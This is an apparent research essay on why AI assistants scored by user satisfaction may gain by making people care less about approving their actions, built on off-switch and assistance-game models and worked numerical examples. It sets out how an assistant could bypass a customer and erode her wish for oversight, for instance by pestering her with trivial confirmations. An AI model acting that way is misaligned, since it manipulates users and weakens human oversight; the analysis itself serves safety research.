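# Incentives for AI assistants to make people care less about their own control

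## How an assistant can gain when people care less about control

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering messages, writing code or booking travel. Developers train these programs by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them towards whatever scores well, and much of the score comes from people's approval. That approval depends on what people want, and many want the assistant to check with them before it acts, or at least want to be able to stop it. If the assistant's behaviour can weaken that wish, training based on satisfaction may reward it for doing so. Work on social media has described the general problem of systems that do better by changing what their users like, but the wish for control is a special case that has drawn less attention.

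Suppose a customer tells her assistant that she has to be in Lisbon for a meeting on Thursday. The assistant can show her the flight it has picked and wait for a yes or no (*asking*), or it can buy the ticket and send her the confirmation (*bypassing*). Software of this kind is already in use. Campbell (2026), in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, reported that the airline considers such agents a security risk and a possible breach of US transport and aviation rules.

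### Two reasons for wanting a say

A restaurant example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon helps explain why the customer would want the assistant to ask. In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), Scanlon observed that he likes to order for himself mostly because he then tends to get food he enjoys. This instrumental reason weakens if he is drunk or doesn't know the cuisine, and it depends on how reliable the alternatives are. In an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may eat better if one of them orders.

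People can have other reasons to want a choice even when somebody else would choose better. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would do a better job of it, because a present he chooses shows his feelings and his attention to what she likes. He might also order his own dinner in front of friends, even if he orders badly, because letting someone else order would amount to admitting that he isn't capable of it. He does not regard his list of reasons as complete, and he notes that having a choice can also be a burden. If a friend and a stranger were competing for a job, he might prefer that the outcome not depend on him.

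A person's *control value*, written k, is how much she cares about making a decision herself, apart from how it turns out. Suppose the assistant buys, without asking, exactly the ticket the customer would have bought, at the same price. Any annoyance she still feels is k. It may be close to zero for a flight to a Thursday meeting, but probably not for a honeymoon. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that the large majority of their experimental subjects valued decision rights beyond any instrumental benefit.

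### The off-switch game, with preferences held fixed

The best-known formal account of why a machine should defer to a person covers only the instrumental reason. It is a type of model called an *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave these models their standard form. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that stands for what the human wants. The human observes θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its values and has to learn more from what the human does.

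This differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, which teaches a system to produce answers that human raters prefer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that feedback training can reward deception because a system can fool its raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true θ, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the human. They also showed that the idea can scale. Their assistant helped people build houses in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs they had in mind, and players needed significantly fewer actions to finish.

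Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the assistance game to a single decision. The robot has a plan, worth some amount U to the human, and it is uncertain about U. It has three moves:

- carry out the plan at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the plan and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0).

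In the Lisbon flight example, with invented numbers, the assistant's information gives an 80 percent chance that the flight suits the customer, which is worth 100 to her, and a 20 percent chance that it clashes with something only she knows about, which would leave her 150 worse off. Bypassing her is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50 on average. Asking her is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, because she approves the good flight and blocks the bad one. The difference of 30 is the *information value of asking*, v, which is the expected gain from letting a person who knows what she wants block bad plans.

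The paper proves more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for her is never worse than the robot's other moves, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The advantage equals the expected losses she would prevent (30 here) or the expected gains the robot would forgo by switching itself off (80), whichever is smaller. The same logic underlies a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value.

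Real people make mistakes, and the result weakens accordingly. If the customer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the flight is good or bad, asking is worth 80 − 110e, and it falls below bypassing once she errs more than about 27 percent of the time. The paper's own example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is the best move when

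σ² · E[π′] > |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left side grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions match her interests. The right side is the loss her overruling would cause if it were random. Making the robot more uncertain would therefore make it defer more, but according to an earlier version of the paper, a robot with no idea what the human wants can do nothing useful for her.

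The payoffs in the off-switch game leave out what matters most for control. They omit the customer's time and trouble in answering a question (the *asking cost*, q). They also value a plan that goes ahead at U whether or not she approved it first, so the human in the game has a control value of zero. Her say therefore depends entirely on v, which shrinks as the assistant gets better at guessing. If the chance of a clash drops from 20 percent to 1 percent, v drops from 30 to 1.5, and a question with an asking cost of 2 is no longer worth asking. If the customer has a positive k, the assistant still has a reason not to bypass her, because doing so loses k on top of the losses from any mistakes. The wider assistance game can include k, since its reward can depend on how the two players act as well as on the result.

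### When the assistant can change what the person wants

All of this assumes that k, like the rest of θ, doesn't change. The 2016 definition calls the reward parameters "static", and in the Minecraft game the program selects the target house before the first move. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant can't alter it. The paper also proves that some such restriction is needed, because if preferences can respond to earlier play in the worst possible way, the losses of any learning method grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But that result concerns an adversary who picks preferences to defeat both players. An assistant that moves preferences towards ones it can easily satisfy is close to the opposite case,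 and its score goes up.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of all these papers, acknowledges the gap in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which lists among the open problems how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy".

Russell's own example is the recommender, the algorithm that selects posts on a social media site. A recommender built to maximise clicks can show people things they like clicking on. Over a longer period it can also change what they click on, because what a person sees today affects her clicks next month, and a person whose clicks are easy to predict yields more of them. An algorithm that maximises the long-run total will therefore learn to make its users more predictable. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm may push users towards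 extremes without anyone having designed it to. The argument assumes that posts can change the user, that the change raises later clicks, and that training counts those later clicks. A recommender trained only on the next click gains nothing from changing what users click on next month, which is why *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) ties the incentive to long-horizon training.

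The same argument applies to control value. Suppose the customer flies forty times a year, and the assistant's score is the sum of her satisfaction with each trip, judged by what she wants at the time. An assistant that always asks loses q on each trip, while one that never asks loses k on each trip, plus the satisfaction lost to mistakes she would have caught. An assistant could also spend the first few months making the questions feel pointless, by pestering her with trivial confirmations or describing the approval screen as something for nervous beginners. Once she no longer minds being bypassed, the assistant stops asking, and she sincerely rates it higher than before. A numerical model is needed to settle how much the assistant gains and when the gain outweighs the lost information.

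Uncertainty about θ does not prevent the assistant from gaining this way. It gives the assistant a reason to learn how much the customer cares about being asked, but that is not a reason to avoid changing how much she cares. The protection against deception does not help either, because nobody has deceived her about the flights. Her true preferences have changed, and the assistant is doing well when judged by the new ones.

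A recommender can make people predictable by pushing them in any of several directions, and the best direction depends on the details of its objective. Control value is different, because a person who cares less about control is easier to serve under a great many objectives. An informal forum post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, comes close to this point. It proposes to detect manipulation by checking whether a person's final values depend sensitively on the AI's initial goal. The check would flag someone whom an AI had turned into a fanatic for one cause. The post concedes that it would miss the "yes-man", who agrees to anything the AI suggests, because AIs with very different goals would all find him useful. The travel customer differs somewhat from the yes-man, who is still asked but whose answers carry no information. She may have excellent judgement and no longer mind whether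 anyone consults it. The post offers an argument and no data, but it suggests that a test built to catch an AI making people enthusiastic about a cause could miss one making them indifferent to control.

### Three ways to oversee less

Suppose that a year later the customer reviews one booking in ten, where she used to review them all. Her control value may have fallen, so that she cares less about having the decision, but the drop in reviews doesn't establish this. She may care as much as ever but believe that checking is less needed because the assistant has been getting the flights right. Or she may have fallen out of the habit, with no change in what she wants or believes.

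Her behaviour looks the same in each case, but she would respond differently if circumstances changed. If she had stopped checking because she trusted the assistant, she would start again as soon as she learned that it had botched several bookings. If she had lost the habit, a confirmation screen shown by default might be enough to get her checking again, and she might welcome it. If she had come to care less about control, the same screen would annoy her, and after news of botched bookings she would check only as much as the better flights made worth the effort.

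Records of real use seldom allow such tests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covered Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Any of the three could explain the rise. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, on the same study, notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which would be surprising if they had stopped caring about control. They seem to oversee the agent by interrupting it instead of approving each step.

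The reason a customer checks less also matters for scoring. If she checks less because the assistant has become reliable, nothing has gone wrong; Scanlon's diner does the same when he lets a friend order. If she checks less because the assistant hides its errors, it has deceived her, and the errors will lower a score based on how her trips actually go. Only a fall in control value changes the standard she judges the assistant by.

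### Incentive, intention and effect

An assistant has an *incentive* to lower a customer's control value if every best-scoring way of behaving includes lowering it. Whether this is true depends on the score and the situation, so it can be worked out on paper. If the assistant could score equally well without lowering control value, it has no incentive in this strict sense, but the score doesn't discourage lowering it either.

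To *intend* that a user care less about control, an assistant would have to represent her attitude, foresee how its messages would change it, and choose them for that reason. Training can produce the same behaviour without any of this. Suppose developers try out several wordings of a confirmation request, and one happens to make customers impatient with confirmations. If those customers later give higher ratings, training will favour that wording, even if nothing in the system planned to change anyone's attitude.

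Whether people actually change is a separate question. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell blames click-maximising algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, but in his later essay he says only that they may contribute to polarisation. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that current ones did. The reader argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain in predictability would probably be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The reader also pointed out that introducing someone to a new video channel can raise her future clicks without changing her tastes. These objections are fair, and they also apply to the travel assistant,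 since a message about free cancellation may stop the customer from checking by giving her a good reason not to bother.

The effect can also occur where no incentive exists. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes recommenders that favour popular items. Users see a narrower selection, come to like what they see, and grow more predictable, which benefits the system's owner even though the change is often unintended. A booking assistant with a convenient "always approve" button could make people care less about control in the same way. Ashton and Franklin add that once people have used an adaptive system for some time, it becomes impossible to know whether it is doing a really good job or has changed their preferences so that it appears to. A customer's five-star rating of the booking assistant therefore wouldn't show which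 had happened.

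## A worked model of an assistant that can wear down control value

A small numerical model shows when an assistant gains by wearing down the travel customer's control value, and how much it gains. The model's numbers are invented for illustration. Each round is one trip. The assistant has a plan, such as a cheap flight with a tight connection, that is worth +10 to the customer with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. She can tell which it is as soon as she sees the plan, but the assistant can't.

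### A single trip

If the assistant bypasses her, the plan goes ahead whether it is good or bad and is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the assistant asks, she approves the plan if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, which gives an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The information value of asking, v, is therefore 7 − 4 = 3.

The plan here has only two possible values, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* uses bell curves when people make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to beliefs of any shape. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. Here they are 0.7, +10, −10, 1 and 1.

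Answering also takes the customer's time, which the model counts as an asking cost q. With q = 5, asking yields 7 − 5 = 2. The idea of counting this burden comes from *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022; CIRL is an older name for assistance games). Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, and is so annoying that it is practically useless. The best-scoring robot weighs the burden of a question against the information it brings, so it sometimes acts on an uncertain plan without asking. Freedman and Gleave think this may be more desirable than constant asking, since the robot still stops when told to.

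A customer who doesn't care about having the decision gets 4 if the assistant bypasses her and 2 if it asks. But if her control value k is 3, being bypassed leaves her with only 1, so the assistant asks. Her control value is the only reason it asks, because the information she supplies is worth less than the time it takes to get it.

### Ten trips

Now let each bypass lower k by 1 until it reaches 0, while asking leaves k alone. The assistant's score is the sum of her satisfaction over all trips, with each trip judged by the control value she has at the time. (Judged throughout by the k she started with, ten bypasses would be worth only 10, so a different scoring rule, or a penalty for changing her, could reverse the result.)

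| Trip | k before the trip | Bypassing yields | Total if always bypassing | Total if always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 34 | 20 |

Bypassing ties with asking after three trips, pulls ahead on the fourth, and leads 34 to 20 after ten. The assistant that always asks earns 70 from good plans and loses 50 by asking. The one that always bypasses also earns 70, but loses 30 on the three bad plans she would have blocked and 6 while her control value is wearing away. It scores higher despite making three bad bookings in ten, and she is sincerely more satisfied overall because it hasn't taken up her time.

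Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. Since only bypasses change k, and every trip counts equally, the total score depends on the number of bypasses and not on their order. Compared with always asking, one or two bypasses lose one point in total, three break even, and each further one adds 2. With four or more trips to come, bypassing her every time scores higher than any other behaviour, so the assistant has an incentive, in the strict sense, to lower k. With three trips it has no such incentive, because always asking scores equally well, and with one or two trips always asking scores best.

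The incentive therefore arises only if the assistant's score counts future trips. An assistant scored on the current trip alone asks every time. If the score covers an unlimited number of trips, with each counting for a fixed fraction of the one before, the assistant scores higher by wearing her down once that fraction exceeds about 0.54. Slower wear delays this gain but doesn't remove it. If each bypass lowered k by only 0.1, the total score from bypassing would match the total from asking after 21 trips, or about six months for the customer who flies forty times a year.

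All of this assumes that bypassing someone makes her mind it less, which arithmetic can't show. If it made her more insistent instead, the assistant would do worse by starting to bypass her.

### When wearing control value down pays

The numbers can be replaced by a general condition. Take a plan that looks good on balance, with an average worth of b. Bypassing yields b − k, and asking yields b + v − q. The assistant does better by asking whenever

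v + k > q.

If the information value of asking, v, is larger than the asking cost, q, the assistant asks even when the customer's control value, k, is 0, so it gains nothing by lowering k. For example, with an asking cost of 2 instead of 5, asking a customer who has no control value yields 5 and bypassing her yields 4. Lowering k can benefit the assistant only if v is less than q, as in the original example, where v is 3 and q is 5.

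That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because enough trips must also remain to recover the early losses. Over T trips, the advantage of always bypassing is T × (q − v) minus the total loss of control value. For ten trips this is 10 × 2 − 6 = 14, the gap between 34 and 20. The incentive also applies to people the assistant already bypasses. A customer with k = 1 gets no questions, because 1 is less than q − v, but she still loses 1 with each bypass, so the score rises if she stops minding.

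When v exceeds q, the score doesn't reward preserving her control value either. An assistant that always asks never incurs the loss k, so its score would be the same if a side effect of its design made her stop caring whether she had the decision. Her indifference would start to affect the score if v later dropped below q.

That can happen in several ways. One, as in the Lisbon flight, is that the assistant gets better at guessing. With a 0.1 chance of a bad plan, v is only 1, so an asking cost of 2 is enough to create the incentive. If the assistant is certain, v is zero. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, concluded that a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The human in their game has no control value. If the human has one, it can replace uncertainty as a reason to ask, but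 only while it lasts.

Another way is for the assistant to know things that the customer doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that writes code to delete files on a computer running version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows whether its code is old or modern. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to block the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty, yet asking about old code does harm because she would block it on version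 1.0, where it works well.

The customer's own mistakes also lower v, as they did for the Lisbon flight. Here an error rate of e reduces v to 3 − 10e, so an asking cost of 2, which looked safe, is unsafe if she errs more than 10 percent of the time. At an error rate of 30 percent, her answers have no net value.

### The Gaussian threshold

For bell-curve beliefs the point at which mistakes cancel the value of asking has an exact formula. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved it on the way to their main subject, which is how several AI agents that would each defer to a human on their own can fail to do so together. They describe the human's mistakes by an irrationality parameter β. She lets a plan worth u go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), so she almost never errs when β is close to zero and decides practically by coin toss when β is very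 large. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², waiting for her is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Once the size of its expected utility exceeds this, the robot stops waiting. It acts at once if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative.

The proof compares the gains from her blocking bad plans with the losses from her blocking good ones, averaged over the bell curve. Rewriting the average moves the centre of the curve from μ to μ − σ²/(2β) and makes the gains on one side of zero mirror the losses on the other. The two cancel if the new centre is at zero, and the losses from her mistakes outweigh the gains if it is above zero. Negative values of μ give a mirror image.

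The travel plan has a mean of 4 and a variance of 84. For a bell curve with the same mean and variance, the threshold is β = 10.5. A person at that level misjudges a plan worth 10 or −10 about 28 percent of the time, close to the 30 percent found above for the plan with two outcomes. But if the assistant learns enough to halve the standard deviation while the mean stays at 4, the threshold drops to a β of about 2.6, so a person has to be more reliable to be worth asking. A person at this new threshold misjudges a plan worth 10 or −10 only about 2 percent of the time, though she errs more often when less is at stake.

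Agrawal and colleagues include neither an asking cost nor a control value, so for plans with a positive mean their threshold is the point where v reaches zero. Beyond it, only the customer's control value can justify asking, even if the asking cost is zero, so wearing that value down can be worthwhile at any asking cost. The incentive can also appear well before the threshold, because v may be positive but still smaller than q.

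### A loss or a bonus

So far k has been a loss that the customer suffers when the assistant bypasses her, as when she resents a purchase made behind her back. It could equally be a bonus that she gets on every trip where the assistant respects her say, as when she enjoys being consulted, with nothing subtracted otherwise. The difference is mere bookkeeping only as long as k is fixed.

| k | Loss version: bypass | Loss version: ask | Bonus version: bypass | Bonus version: ask | Better choice in both |
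|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | ask |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | either |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | bypass |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | bypass |

In every row, asking scores k − 2 more than bypassing in both versions. Doing nothing also compares the same way with the other options in both versions if it earns the bonus, as it should, since it bypasses nobody. But as k falls from 3 to 0, the best available score rises from 2 to 4 in the loss version and drops from 5 to 4 in the bonus version. An assistant scored by the bonus version has no reason to wear the customer down, because asking her already earns more than bypassing ever could.

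The assistant gains by raising k instead. If each question made her enjoy being consulted a little more, adding 1 to k, ten trips with questions would yield 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 14, a total of 95, against 50 if k stayed at 3. This works even on someone who starts with no control value. Asking her yields 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on the first five trips, a total of 20, which is the same as five bypasses yield, and asking pulls ahead on the sixth. The assistant would also be tampering with what she wants, because it would make her enjoy being consulted when she hadn't before, and then keep asking her questions that aren't worth her time.

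Real people are probably somewhere in between. If half of k is a loss and half a bonus, the customer with k = 3 yields 3.5 when asked. She would yield 4 if her control value fell to 0, and 4.5 if it rose to 5. The assistant can then gain by lowering or raising her control value, and which it tries depends on which is easier.

Her past choices can't show which version is right. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) study how to infer what people want from what they do. They assume that people choose better options more often, though not always, and show that choices then depend only on differences in value between the available actions. Raising the value of every action in a situation by the same amount leaves behaviour unchanged. To get a unique answer, an analyst has to add a convention, such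 as giving one reference action a value of zero. If bypassing is set to zero, k appears as a bonus for asking, and if asking is set to zero, k appears as a loss from bypassing. Benavoli and colleagues describe a related limit, in which a robot can learn how a cook ranks different amounts of butter in a risotto but not how much satisfaction each amount gives.

The same mathematics shows why the convention stops being harmless once k can change. A reward r(a, s), which depends on the action a and the situation s, produces exactly the same behaviour as

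r(a, s) + c(s) − γ · E[c(s′)],

where c is any amount attached to a situation, s′ is the next situation and γ is the weight on the future. If k never changes, the subtracted term is the same for every action and can be left out, so adding a constant bonus changes no choice. If bypassing lowers k, the subtracted term differs between asking and bypassing. The bonus version leaves it out, so it is no longer the loss version in disguise, and the two can recommend different behaviour.

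Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reached a more drastic conclusion about learned rewards in general. Ambiguity in a reward is often harmless when a system uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. But for many kinds of data, if actions lead to different results in a new environment, the learned reward may take practically any value wherever the two environments differ. Their proof lets rewards depend on the situation an action leads to, so it doesn't transfer directly to this model. The change in this model is still of the same type, because bypassing a customer whose control value responds to the assistant has a consequence that it lacked when k was fixed.

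Economists have encountered this problem in models of choice over time. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that such conventions are harmless for predicting the effect of a known addition to profits, but cause important biases when the change is to how one situation leads to the next. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) adds that predictions about observable choices are the safest, while conclusions about changes in welfare may depend on the convention. An assistant's satisfaction score is a measure of welfare, and the incentive to change k depends on comparing that score across different values of k.

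More records of the same customer accepting or skipping questions would therefore not help a developer choose between the versions, but choices that affect her own future control value might. She could say whether she wants to keep caring about control, but that is a preference about her preferences, and an assistant may be able to influence it too.

### What the standard proofs assume

Proofs about assistance games usually exclude this problem through their assumptions. For example, Garber and colleagues keep the payoffs of the original off-switch game, which leave out both q and k, and they acknowledge that this makes human feedback free.

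The other assumption is that the human's preferences can change between rounds but not in response to the assistant, a condition Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call oblivious. They judge performance by regret, the gap between what the human and assistant earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. With their learning algorithms, the human and assistant earn, in the long run, at least about 63 percent of what that best pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

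They use a guessing game to show why they need the condition. There are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and the pair scores a point when the assistant names the right preference. For any sequence of preferences, a fixed code for the two most common ones would have been right at least two thirds of the time. But an opponent who sees the earlier rounds can always pick a preference that the pair will get right with probability at most one half. The pair therefore falls behind the best fixed code by at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long the game lasts. Because the opponent is hostile, the theorem doesn't show that an assistant would do badly with a customer who is getting easier to please, but the positive results don't cover that case either.

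Extending those results to preferences that respond to the assistant wouldn't be enough, because wearing down control value barely increases regret. When the assistant bypasses the customer on all ten trips, her control value k falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then stays at 0. The best fixed rule for that sequence asks her when k is 3 and bypasses her when k is 1 or 0, for a total of 35. The assistant scored 34, so its regret is 1, and it stays at 1 however many trips follow. If the assistant always asks, k stays at 3, the best fixed rule also asks every time, and regret is 0. Both assistants are nearly perfect by this measure, even though the first customer has lost all of her control value.

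## Which version of a person should judge the assistant

Regret hardly separates the two travel assistants because it measures each trip against what the customer wants at the time. A developer could instead judge the trips by what she wanted when she signed up, what she wants at the end, or what she would have wanted if she had never used an assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight scoring rules, including ones based on these choices, and concludes that each either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that the assistant often does best by doing nothing. None of the paper's examples concerns the wish to be consulted, but its framework also covers the travel model. One of the rules fails on that model in the opposite way from how it fails in the paper.

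### Preferences the assistant can change

The usual model of a machine acting over time is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule that gives the chances of each next situation, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues keep everything except the single reward function. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the person can be in any of several states θ, each with its own reward function, and the chances of what happens next take the form

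T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

T is the probability of each next situation together with each next version of the person, given the present situation s, the present version of the person θ and the assistant's action a. An action can therefore change the customer as well as her bookings. Each version can also score steps that happen while a different version is in place, so we can ask how the customer with k = 3 would score a ticket bought after she has stopped caring.

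In the paper's framework, θ covers anything in the person's head that affects how she scores an action, including beliefs and moods. In the travel model, θ is only k. The difference matters because a customer who checks less after learning that the assistant is reliable has a new θ in the paper's sense, even though her control value hasn't changed.

A *policy* is a complete plan of what the assistant does in every circumstance. It influences the person if the likely course of θ differs from its course under an inactive assistant, which never does anything. The paper uses *incentive* in the strict sense given earlier, which also covers helpful changes and accidental side effects. In the travel model, k stays at 3 whether the assistant is inactive or always asks, so always asking does not influence the customer, but a single bypass does. Carroll and colleagues admit that inactivity is hard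 to define in practice. Without an assistant, the customer might book for herself, ring a travel agent or stay at home, and her feelings about control might change differently in each case.

A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best for every version of the person that could come about. The travel customer's ten trips are an example. With k = 3, she wants the assistant to ask every time, because she values always asking at 20 and always bypassing her at 10. With k = 0, she wants it never to ask, because she values always asking at 20 and always bypassing her at 40. If the information value of asking exceeded the asking cost, asking would be best for every k, which would remove both the ambiguity and the incentive to make her care less about control.

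Carroll and colleagues argue that listing k among the facts of the situation, next to the flight times, and using one reward function that takes it into account doesn't settle which version of the person should judge the assistant. They say this approach either scores each step by the person's current preferences, which is one debatable choice among several, or leaves open which preferences to use.

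### The conspiracy theorist and the poet

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. If the system does nothing, Bob goes back to his original self. The original Bob and the conspiracy-theorist Bob score the system's actions as follows.

| | Shows conspiracies | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

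Suppose Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at that step. Two steps of conspiracies total −100 + 100 = 0, while two steps of doing nothing total 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 for conspiracies and 30 for doing nothing. With three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to convert Bob at once and keep him that way, although the original Bob never wanted it.

A critic might object that if Bob really dreaded conversion, he would have put the loss at far more than 100. Carroll and colleagues answer that raising his numbers to prevent the conversion would be strategic voting. The converted Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and the two would keep raising them forever.

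They then give the same numbers to Diana, who is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants to keep getting them when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula based only on the mathematics can recommend both. The same problem arises with falls in control value. An anxious traveller who learns to let go of trivial bookings could have exactly the same numbers as a contented one whom the assistant has pestered into indifference.

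If the original self does all the scoring, the assistant gains nothing by changing what the person wants, because the standards are already fixed. This doesn't protect the person enough, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If the original Derek scores every step, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him forever. But living as a poet turns him against that life, and the Derek living it would score it at −10 a step.

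A travel customer who starts with k = 1 is in a similar position. She would slightly prefer the assistant to buy without asking (3 against 2), so an assistant that serves her original preferences does that, and her control value falls to 0. Unlike Derek, she doesn't end up unhappy, but she never chose to stop caring about control altogether.

### Long and short horizons

Whether it pays to convert Bob depends on how many steps count towards the score, which is the *planning horizon*. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for scoring by current preferences. It covers cases with just two versions of a person, in which some action of the assistant turns the old version into the new one, nothing turns her back, and chance plays no part in what follows an action. Let r̄ be the average score per step over an unlimited run. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive ε,

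r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε,

where s′ is the situation just after the change, s₀ is the starting situation, and the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change her. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, all of the best-scoring policies change her. In words, if people eventually yield a higher average score once the assistant has changed them, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will change them.

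The proof works because the assistant loses a fixed amount in reaching the new version. Divided by a growing number of steps, that loss shrinks towards zero, while the gain per step stays above ε. If a single bypass took the travel customer's k straight from 3 to 0, the theorem would apply to her directly. Each later trip would yield 4, against 2 for asking, and bypassing would be ahead by 5 to 4 after the second trip. In the worked model, her k passes through 2 and 1 on the way, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover, but the same reasoning holds.

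Short horizons can also be unsafe, as clickbait shows. Suppose a recommender can show a user either clickbait or ordinary news. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it disillusions her with the recommendations, and her later scores drop. A system that looks only one step ahead picks clickbait every time, while one that looks two or more steps ahead at each choice picks news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

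A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow ones time to make up for early losses, but it also counts delayed harm in the score. Whether influence is worthwhile can therefore change more than once as the horizon grows. In one case the paper constructs, influence is possible from a horizon of 2 steps, worthwhile at horizons of 6 to 15, and no longer worthwhile at 16. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could also let a recommender learn to addict its users.

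Scoring an assistant over a longer period could discourage or encourage bypassing, depending on how customers react. If they come to resent being bypassed, an unrequested purchase at a good price might earn a high rating today but lose their trust by next month, and only an assistant scored on next month's ratings would hold back. If they get used to it, as in the worked model, the longer period gives the assistant a reason to bypass them.

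It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. In 2016 YouTube chose each video separately, but by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session. By the same reasoning, a travel assistant that picks each message by its predicted effect on whether the customer renews her subscription could have an effective horizon of a year.

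### Eight rules on ten trips

Let R(θ, t) be the score that version θ of the customer gives to step t. Her original version is θ₀, her version at step t is θₜ, and her final version, after h steps, is θₕ. The table applies the eight rules to ten trips with a customer who starts at k = 3 and would have stayed there without an assistant.

| Preferences that count | What the assistant maximises | Always bypassing | Always asking |
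|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Σ R(θₜ, t) | 34 | 20 |
| Final | Σ R(θₕ, t) | 40 | 20 |
| Initial | Σ R(θ₀, t) | 10 | 20 |
| Natural | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inactivity) · R(θ, t) | 10 | 20 |
| Privileged | Σ R(θ*, t), for a θ* the developer picks | 10 if k* = 3, 40 if k* = 0 | 20 |
| Current, one step at a time | R(θₜ, t) | 1 (first trip) | 2 (first trip) |
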